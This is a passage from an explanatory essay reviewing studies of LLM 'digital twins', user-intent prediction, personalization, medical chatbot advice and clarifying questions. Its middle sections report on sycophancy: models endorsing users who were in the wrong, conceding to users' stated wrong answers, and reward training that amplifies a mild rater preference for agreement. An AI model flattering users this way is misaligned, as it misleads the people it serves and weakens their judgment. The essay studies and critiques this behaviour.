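### Five hundred answers per person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, run by a team based mostly at Columbia University. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances. They then took part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. To create each person's "digital twin", the researchers put all of that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, in GPT-4.1's prompt. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person,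 and with no personal information.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy comes from how people in general answer such questions. Predictions based on this alone beat random answers by 0.105, and adding everything the researchers knew about a person improved accuracy by only another 0.014. The difference between using the full data and using demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

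The full data did improve the correlations, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people ($0.197^2 \approx 0.04$). Not all of that correlation comes from personal information, since the model that received none still reached 0.080. It could do so because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

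For some questions, the additional data made a big difference. When people rated how much they felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at distinguishing people who felt less in control from those who felt more, but their predictions were not noticeably closer to each person's actual answer.

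Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier data. Their highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down. A summary a tenth as long as the full data did about as well.

### Too much like everyone, or like their group

Peng and colleagues call one of the twins' faults *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin with full data were on average closer to those of the model with no personal data (0.175 away) than to those of the actual person (0.252 away).

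They call another fault *stereotyping*. The same twins, which had received 500 answers, were only 0.132 away from twins that had received just 14 demographic facts. So the answers mostly shifted the model's predictions to where the demographics alone would have.

The narrow spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ideal forecaster would show it too. If a twin always gave the guess that minimizes its expected squared error, the spread of its guesses would be

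$$\text{SD(guesses)} = r \times \text{SD(answers)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers. This is the hedged reply to "Should I quit my job?" in another form: when the evidence about someone is weak, the best guess stays near the average. Making the twins more varied without giving them better evidence would only make them more wrong. Distances from real people also include the randomness in how people answer, which no twin could match. The low correlations and the tie with demographics are more convincing signs that the twins captured little about individuals.

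### Two hours of interview

An earlier Stanford-led project had a much more encouraging result. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their childhoods, work, health, money and politics for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

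That percentage is a ratio, and it doesn't start at zero. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 in their revised analysis from late 2026 and reported how often each method exactly matched the participant's answer.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
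| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, given both | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the headline ratio ($59.3/79.5$). A more useful figure is how much of the distance from that stock answer to people's own consistency a method covers, which is the same idea as Garg's headroom for probes. For the interview this is

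$$\frac{69.4 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = 50\%.$$

Demographics cover 5% of the distance, the interview with survey answers covers 67%, and the fine-tuned model covers 79%. The fine-tuned model needed other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, which a chatbot talking to a stranger wouldn't have. But fine-tuning alone achieved little. With only demographics, the same model matched 62.2% of answers, so almost all of its advantage came from the interviews and surveys.

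Park and colleagues also repeated the tests of individuation and stereotyping, and found that a twin can match the person more often than it matches either the generic answers or the stereotype. With demographics alone, the model's predictions matched its own generic answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. They also matched the person's answers slightly more often than they matched the demographic predictions (69%), but with the interview alone they did not.

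Using interviews instead of demographics improved the older and newer models' predictions by similar amounts, 9.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was about four points better than GPT-4o with either source. It still matched 67.1% of answers after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

Several of the researchers have since founded companies that sell simulations of people, or hold shares in them, though the study's design and data collection came first.

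### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the twin's across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated them across people. As with the values questionnaire, a correlation across questions can be high even when the model knows nothing about the person, because a twin that follows the typical pattern will correlate well with nearly everyone. In an appendix, Park and colleagues report both kinds of correlation for personality scores and for five games in which participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate.

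| | Across questions, within one person | Across people, within one question |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, interview | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality, participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Games, interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Games, demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Games, participants two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, the model with demographics has the higher score in the left-hand column but can barely predict who will be more generous than whom. The interviews help a little with that, but the model still falls far short of people's own consistency.

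The studies also differ in how much the twin's information overlapped with the questions. Peng and colleagues pointed out that nobody outside the Stanford project could check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered. Park and colleagues have since compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because they overlapped. On the remaining 150, the ratio for GPT-4o is 83%. Even so, the interviews directly state the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using such clues is a useful ability for a chatbot, but it differs from predicting how somebody will react to something they have never discussed.

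How well the predictions track individual differences seems to depend most on the kind of question. For the interview twins, the correlation across people was an estimated 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.11 in the games. The survey figure estimates the correlation between underlying opinions, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers people tick. The mega-study's average of 0.197 falls between the survey and game figures. Its outcomes were mostly reactions to new material, such as a particular article or job advertisement, and a person's general attitudes may have little effect on those reactions.

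Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same split between measures in several other models. They gave DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models the earlier data from the Columbia project's participants. Average accuracy over 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across the questions in a task were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

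Some of the twins' errors occurred because the model's answers drew on facts that the person didn't know. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls their guesses towards it. The twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, so they couldn't show how the people they represented would guess without knowing it.

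When Zhang and Ma had the models predict personality answers, giving them only the information most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as giving them everything, and far better than giving them demographics. They also used some of the participants' real answers to correct the twins' average error on each question. This removed almost all of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people on individual questions, because adjusting an average can't add information about individuals, as with the twins that gave Ana and Dev the same answer.

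### Right about the experiment, wrong about the people

Twins can reproduce a psychological effect across a group even when they don't predict individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 experiments using twins from the Columbia project that ran on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In one, describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

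The reverse also happened in an experiment on how proportions influence judgments. The twins' average effect pointed in the wrong direction, but their correlation with individuals was 0.26, the highest of all 12.

A single answer in an experiment like this is partly noise, so even a perfect twin's answers would correlate with the person's at well below 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, where knowing a person's party should help predict their answers, and tried six models, including GPT-5.4. Newer models and fuller participant descriptions improved some results, but they didn't reliably make the twins informative enough to replace any of the human answers.

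### Looking up what the same person meant before

Twins predict people's answers to researchers' questions. A chatbot has the related problem of working out what a user wants from an ambiguous request, and the user's past requests may help. Someone who highlights a technical term while reading may want a definition, a comparison with similar terms or the history of the idea. If they have wanted definitions in similar places before, that is some evidence that they want one now.

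Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, built a small model that uses such evidence. It has a library of each user's past situations, each labelled with what the user intended and a sentence explaining how the situation showed it. The model can name the intent in a new situation directly, or it can first write one or more possible explanations in the style of the stored ones, retrieve the user's records with the most similar explanations, and then infer the intent. Matching on explanations works better than matching on situations, because two passages about the same subject can prompt different requests.

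The model also has to learn when to consult the records. During training it makes eight attempts at each example. If a proportion $\alpha$ of them are correct, a correct direct answer gets an extra reward of $\alpha$ and a correct answer after a lookup gets $1-\alpha$. When six of the eight are correct, for example, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Wrong answers carry matching penalties. The model therefore learns to answer easy cases directly and to consult the records for hard ones.

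Liu and colleagues tested it on passages highlighted by 23 readers, characters' lines in scripted dialogue, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The table gives the percentage of intents each model identified correctly.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, no history | Gemini 3 Flash with history | Qwen3-4B trained without history | IntPro on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | 32.4% | 40.2% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
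| Scripted dialogue | 41.4% | 46.1% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| Weibo posts | 46.3% | 67.7% | 77.2% | 79.6% |

Gemini's 21-point gain on Weibo is the most striking result, but much of it may have little to do with individual users. When all seven posting intents count equally, however rare, Gemini's score rose only from 41.6% to 44.5%, which suggests that the retrieved examples mainly taught it which labels were common. BERT, a much older and smaller model trained on labelled posts without retrieving anyone's history, scored 67.5%.

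Comparing the two versions of Qwen3-4B gives a more cautious estimate of 2.5 to 7 points, though IntPro also had an additional stage of training. Liu and colleagues designed a comparison to isolate the effect of the reward for deciding when to look back. The reward added 1.7 to 6.6 points of accuracy, but both models could consult the user's history. To find out how much of the benefit is personal, researchers could run the swap test by giving the model another user's library. If it did just as well, the records would be serving as general examples of how people express intentions.

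### One person in different situations

IntPro records each intention with the situation it arose in. Most profiles leave out the situation, and Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that this is why adding detail to them doesn't help enough. The same person may be formal in a meeting and joke at dinner. Decades of personality research have found that behaviour related to a trait varies more within a person than between people.

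Some of this variation is easy to predict, since nearly everyone is more formal in meetings. Reactions peculiar to one person in one kind of situation are harder to predict. Suppose the pharmacist and the graphic designer rate how blunt they want a chatbot to be on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | About work | About family |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 6 | 2 |
| Graphic designer | 2 | 6 |

Each person and each topic averages 4. A profile that recorded a general liking for bluntness would predict 4 and be wrong by 2 every time. Measuring each person's average more precisely would not improve the predictions.

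Harry and Feng turn this into a proof. Let $\Delta_{p,c}$ be the part of person $p$'s reaction to context $c$ that neither the context nor the type of person explains, and let $R_{p,c}$ be what remains of the simulated reaction after removing the averages for the person and the context. For any simulation built on a fixed profile, they show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_{p,c}, \Delta_{p,c}) = 0,$$

however large the model is. They make two assumptions. The profile must contain no information about $\Delta$, and neither must the choice of situations in which the person appears. If a little information leaks in, a small correlation becomes possible.

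Harry and Feng's proof depends almost entirely on its first assumption. The profile "wants bluntness about work but not about family" would predict the pharmacist's ratings correctly, although its text never changes. They accept that a profile drawn from someone's behaviour across situations could break the assumption. Their proof therefore applies to profiles made of demographics and general traits, and it doesn't rule out a fixed record of how a person acts in different settings. A two-hour interview probably contains some of that information.

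Harry and Feng also tested their argument on 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts from each in different forums and personality scores for every post. Only about 1% of the variation in the real scores was between people. When Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users from fixed profiles, each simulated user behaved much the same in every forum, and 91% of the variation was between people, or 80% if the prompt also mentioned the forum. Harry and Feng's own design first picks an identity that the situation might bring out, such as parent or employee, and has the model act it out, which reduced the share of variation between people to 29%.

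But the design was no better at predicting how individuals would react. Its correlation with people's specific reactions was 0.004, compared with 0.026 and 0.025 for the two kinds of fixed profile. The simulated users now changed from one forum to another, as real users do, but their changes didn't match those of the particular users they represented. Harry and Feng say that the test cannot distinguish between correlations this small.

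The 1% figure is compatible with people having stable personalities. One post is weak evidence of how extraverted somebody is, and part of the variation between posts must come from their topics and from scoring errors. When Park and colleagues' participants described their own personalities twice, two weeks apart, the correlation across people was 0.86. People can describe themselves consistently and still write very differently from one forum to the next, so a chatbot that relied on the description could easily misjudge a particular message. The pharmacist's conscientiousness score, for example, would have been the same on the evening she filled in most of the form as on the evenings she avoided the personal statement.

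## Does fitting the answer to the asker make it more correct?

A chatbot that knew what a person wanted and thought could use this to help them or to please them. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and hopes the answer is yes. The reply is accurate if what it says about ibuprofen and blood pressure is true. It benefits him if it leads him to do something that is better for his health. He may well prefer "a few days won't hurt" to a correct warning, so his approval doesn't show that the reply was accurate or helped him. Studies of tailored answers often measure accuracy, benefit or approval and then draw conclusions about one of the others.

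### How ratings reward agreement

The model that developers train to predict raters' judgments, called a reward model, gives each reply a score $r$. Developers adjust it until the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Suppose that replies A and B are equally clear and accurate, but A agrees with the asker, and raters choose it 60% of the time. The difference in scores is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Next, the developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour, $\pi_0$. In theory, the best compromise for a message $x$ and reply $y$ is

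$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot drift further. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 98% of the time, although the raters only mildly preferred it. The numbers are invented, and real training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum, but a slight taste for agreement can clearly become a strong habit.

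Steven James, a computer scientist quoted in Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026), adds that a user who keeps chatting also signals enjoyment. Neither a rating nor a longer chat shows whether the advice worked.

Sycophancy here means modelling what the asker wants to hear instead of what would serve them. It may need very little modelling, because a system can just agree with whatever people say. But an example in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needs more. Someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the person's words but gives the reassurance they were probably hoping for. A model could correctly infer why someone wrote a message and still give bad advice.

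### What agreement does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

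| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. People often described the models that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

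In the imagined disputes, endorsement moved people away from the forum's verdict, yet they preferred the endorsing replies, so their approval was a poor guide to accuracy. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody else judged who had been right in the participants' own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues say in a 2025 preprint of the same work that they deliberately looked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to. The experiments also had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so disapproval may have lowered people's confidence as much as endorsement raised it.

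The same researchers tested how often 11 models endorsed users' actions, and report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This figure seems to be an average difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero on one of the three sets of messages. That set contained posts by people the forum had condemned, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. On general requests for advice, the typical model took an explicit position in only 885 of 3,027 replies.

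Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages that developed their thoughts further. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one. Feeling that you have learned something is still a form of approval, though, and the longer messages may show only that people were defending themselves.

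### A flattering adviser that still helped

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made with and without first talking to an LLM, and got a result few experts had expected. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

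The chatbots were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's existing leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that these conversations would push people further in that direction. Instead, the gap between people who started with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more supportive of people's leanings, the gap narrowed less but didn't widen.

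Their explanation is that even a flattering reply can include facts and arguments the person had missed. This may also help reconcile their result with Cheng and colleagues'. A chatbot can explain how tax bands work whichever way the user leans, but in a quarrel the most important missing information is often the other person's side, which the chatbot hasn't heard. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person.

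But a smaller gap between people isn't always a benefit. How much to give a stranger depends partly on a person's values, and a chatbot that raised the same few points with everyone would make their decisions more alike, whether or not that suited them. Participants felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but on the subjective tasks the experiment had no independent measure of whether they had.

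The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, which participants found less useful and less enjoyable. People may like agreement up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already close to it. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found a similar average level of sycophancy, with no clear rise over time.

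### Adding a profile of the user

None of these experiments gave the chatbot a description of the person it was advising. Kelley and Riedl (2026) did so in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, using nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They created 500 imaginary people by drawing their age, income, education, intelligence and personality traits at random. Each model answered the same questions with and without one of these profiles, and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, compared the two replies. The table shows how often the judge chose the reply written with the profile, so 50% would mean the profile made no difference.

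| Which reply is more... | Personal advice | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Tentative in its wording | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Inclined to hold the user responsible | not tested | 50.3% |

Profiles therefore made the models gentler but no more likely to excuse people who had behaved badly. When giving personal advice, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often if they had a profile.

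In a third task, the model argued for a position and the user replied, "I strongly disagree with your argument." The judge rated the reply written with a profile as more open to the user's view 72.6% of the time. Kelley and Riedl conclude that a profile makes the model more independent of the user's beliefs when it acts as an adviser, but less independent when it acts as a social peer in a debate.

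Their evidence for the second half is weaker. The judge's instructions defined openness in a debate as more hedging, more questions and less confidence. In the advice task, Kelley and Riedl counted hedging as tone, and it rose there too. So the models may have done much the same thing in both roles under different labels. The study also never varied the role while keeping the task the same, which would have separated the effect of being a peer from the effect of being in a debate.

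In a more direct test, one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another attacked it. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not reliably change how often it switched sides. It switched more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, such as how an issue had affected their family. The same happened when the defender was helping an imaginary user towards a long-term goal, such as keeping to a budget, and the user kept pressing for something that conflicted with that goal. Giving in to the user is a failure to help, but changing sides in the debates may not be, because the topics were contestable and the instructions allowed the model to reconsider if it found the arguments compelling.

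The advice result also needs some caution, because a reply can challenge how someone sees a problem and still be wrong. One question was how to avoid regretting big purchases. Given a profile of an anxious person, a model might reply that the real problem is anxiety, and the judge would count that as independence. But the profiles had nothing to do with the people who first asked the questions, so a diagnosis based on a profile would be a guess. It would also resemble the unsupported claims that Sun and colleagues found when models knew three facts about a user.

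In a check on the debate task with Qwen3 235B, most of the effect came from telling the model a few basic facts about the user. A profile reduced to demographics made the reply to a disagreeing user more open 83.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a full profile. A passage of about the same length about Washington, DC, had no effect.

The models did react to one feature of the personality profiles, which was how much the imaginary person would like validation. GPT-4o mini rated this on a five-point scale, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a more open reply by about 1.8 ($e^{0.57}$). The models did this without being instructed to, which is some evidence of sycophancy based on a user model, though GPT-4o mini rated both the people and the replies.

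### When the correct answer is known

As a control, Kelley and Riedl used 999 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law. They first recorded each model's answers to the bare questions, then added a sentence expressing the user's strong belief in a particular wrong answer, with or without a profile.

| Average change in accuracy | Wrong belief only | Wrong belief and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | −14 points | −15 points |
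| Law | −15 points | −16 points |

The user's stated belief caused nearly all the loss in accuracy, and who the user was hardly mattered. Some models lost only 2 or 3 points, while others lost about 30. On the law questions, Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the wrong answer 67.8% of the time without a profile and 57.2% with one, the only significant effect of a profile in that subject.

This is reassuring about profiles, but the control doesn't show whether a profile could make an answer more accurate, because Kelley and Riedl never tested one without the wrong belief. A profile could hardly have helped anyway, since the correct answer to a question about criminal procedure is the same for everyone.

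### The facts a patient leaves out

The right answer to a medical question depends on the patient, who usually has to supply the relevant facts without knowing which ones they are. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

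Each participant read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
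| Models during chats with participants | 66% to 73% | not reported |
| Participants after those chats | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The table shows two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, models named one about 26 percentage points less often in a chat than when they had the full scenario. This drop reflects both facts that users left out and facts that models misread, which Bean and colleagues don't separate. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in the chats. Models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per chat, only a third of them correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

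The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One model recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

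Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than the results for choosing an action, because the models chose the wrong action over 40% of the time even when given all the facts.

The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and all three are now old. Tests of newer systems have mostly used prepared cases instead of human users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 cases to the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model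 capability, drives triage failure*, blame the format of that test, which forced the model to choose a lettered answer and kept it from asking questions. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages written as a patient might write them.

Such messages are closer to real use, but whoever writes them still decides what the patient mentions. Bean and colleagues showed how much this matters by repeating their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would struggle with. It is therefore unclear whether the newest chatbots have closed the gap. They may ask better questions, but part of the loss came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion.

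### Facts that change the right answer

Knowing more about the asker can reveal that a sensible answer is wrong for them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and scored the risk of each reply twice, once on its own and once alongside lasting health information about the user. With that information, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. Between 5.6% and 9.9% moved the other way, usually because the hazard didn't apply to that user.

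Fitness and lifestyle advice had looked among the safest until the researchers took the user into account. An exercise plan that is excellent for most people can be dangerous for someone with a heart condition. The rescored conversations show that personal context can change which answer is right, but not that a chatbot given that context would answer correctly.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested this more directly by adding up to five facts about a user to requests for health and financial advice. For the most vulnerable users, the safety score of the financial advice rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale. Scores that took the user's full circumstances into account were still about a point lower than scores that ignored them, so five facts helped but were not enough.

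*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports larger gains. Eight models that can read images scored better on all five safety measures when they had the user's background. Without it, they scored only about 1 to 1.5 on two of the measures, but one of these was how well the reply was tailored to the user, and a model that has no information about the user could hardly do well on that. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* reports that structured clinical information about patients with back pain generally made both models' diagnoses more accurate, though they still missed signs of serious disease.

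Whether a detail can improve accuracy depends on whether it bears on the answer. Let $y$ be a possible answer to question $q$, and $u$ a fact about the asker. A system that uses $u$ perfectly can be right at least as often as one that ignores it:

$$E_u\big[\max_y P(y \mid q,u)\big] \;\geq\; \max_y P(y \mid q).$$

The two sides are equal if $u$ contains no information about which answer is right. Suppose a running plan is safe for 90% of the people who ask about it. A chatbot that says yes to everyone will be right 90% of the time, and one that identifies everyone with a dangerous condition could always be right. Suppose also that half of the askers hope for a yes and half for an excuse not to run, and that these hopes are unrelated to their health. A chatbot that fits its answers to these hopes will be right only half the time ($0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1$), which is 40 percentage points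 worse than saying yes to everyone.

Messages often mix relevant facts with other people's opinions. In the test of ChatGPT Health, some patients mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, such comments multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion may be useful if the relative has seen the patient, but it shouldn't usually outweigh the symptoms.

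What a person wants can be a relevant fact. The pharmacist's wish to get off night shifts affects what she should do about her application. If she also wants to hear that she isn't lazy, that may be a reason to phrase the answer kindly, but it has no bearing on whether she is lazy.

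## What would a model need in order to follow an asker's reasoning?

The pharmacist's eight words leave out most of what matters, so a model would have to ask her for the rest. It would also have to work with her even if she hasn't decided what she wants, and drop its first explanation of her delay if her answers don't fit it. Researchers have built systems that try to do each of these things, though nearly always with another language model simulating the person.

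### Asking before answering

Chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected real requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for a good answer. They then removed information in two steps. For example, one request was to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. They first removed the purpose, leaving "Work on this article" with the format and focus still stated, and then removed those details too, leaving "Help me work on this article".

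The test covered seven models and 250 requests, each in all three versions. On the vaguest version, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, asked a question before and after two attempts to change its behaviour.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete request | Purpose removed | Purpose and details removed |
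|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Told to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Trained to ask | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

Telling the model to ask made it ask almost as often when nothing was missing. Training worked much better. For each stage of a conversation, a stronger model proposed several questions and a simulated user answered them. Each question earned a reward $R$ for the information it brought out and for how good the final answer could still become. The training then compared it with the alternatives at the same stage,

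$$\hat{A} = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of their rewards, and gave questions with a higher $\hat{A}$ more weight.

Some of the direct answers were probably fine. Anyone who reads "work on this article, five bullet points" can guess that the person wants a summary, so it is only weak evidence of a fault that models rarely asked about the middle version. The scoring also counted each first reply as either asking or answering, which doesn't fit a reply that gives a provisional answer and ends with a question. The results for the vaguest version are more worrying, because a model that doesn't ask there has to make up the task.

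The trained model's habit of asking questions carried over only partly to other material. On a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, it asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. The simulated user also supplied a missing fact whenever a question matched it, whereas people give half-answers or change the subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their gains as an upper bound.

### When the answers mislead

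Asking a question helps a model only if it can use the answer. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this with planning puzzles in which a person has told a robot only some of their goals. Their everyday example is a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, meaning at the end of the month and by credit card. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

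In the puzzles, the person also has mistaken beliefs about the robot's starting position. The model is given the robot's goals, its actual starting position, the starting position the person believes it has, and the plan the person expects it to follow. The model must use these to name all of the person's goals, including the hidden ones. For example, a plan that calibrates a camera suggests that the person wants a photograph.

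None of the four models wrote a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about whether they usually do, because the prompts asked what the goals could be and specified a format for the final answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told three models to write questions. A fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was given the person's true goals and answered the questions, and the three models then tried again. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each model named exactly the right goals before and after receiving the answers, with the task worded the same way both times.

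| | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after asking | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering parcels | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Directing rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

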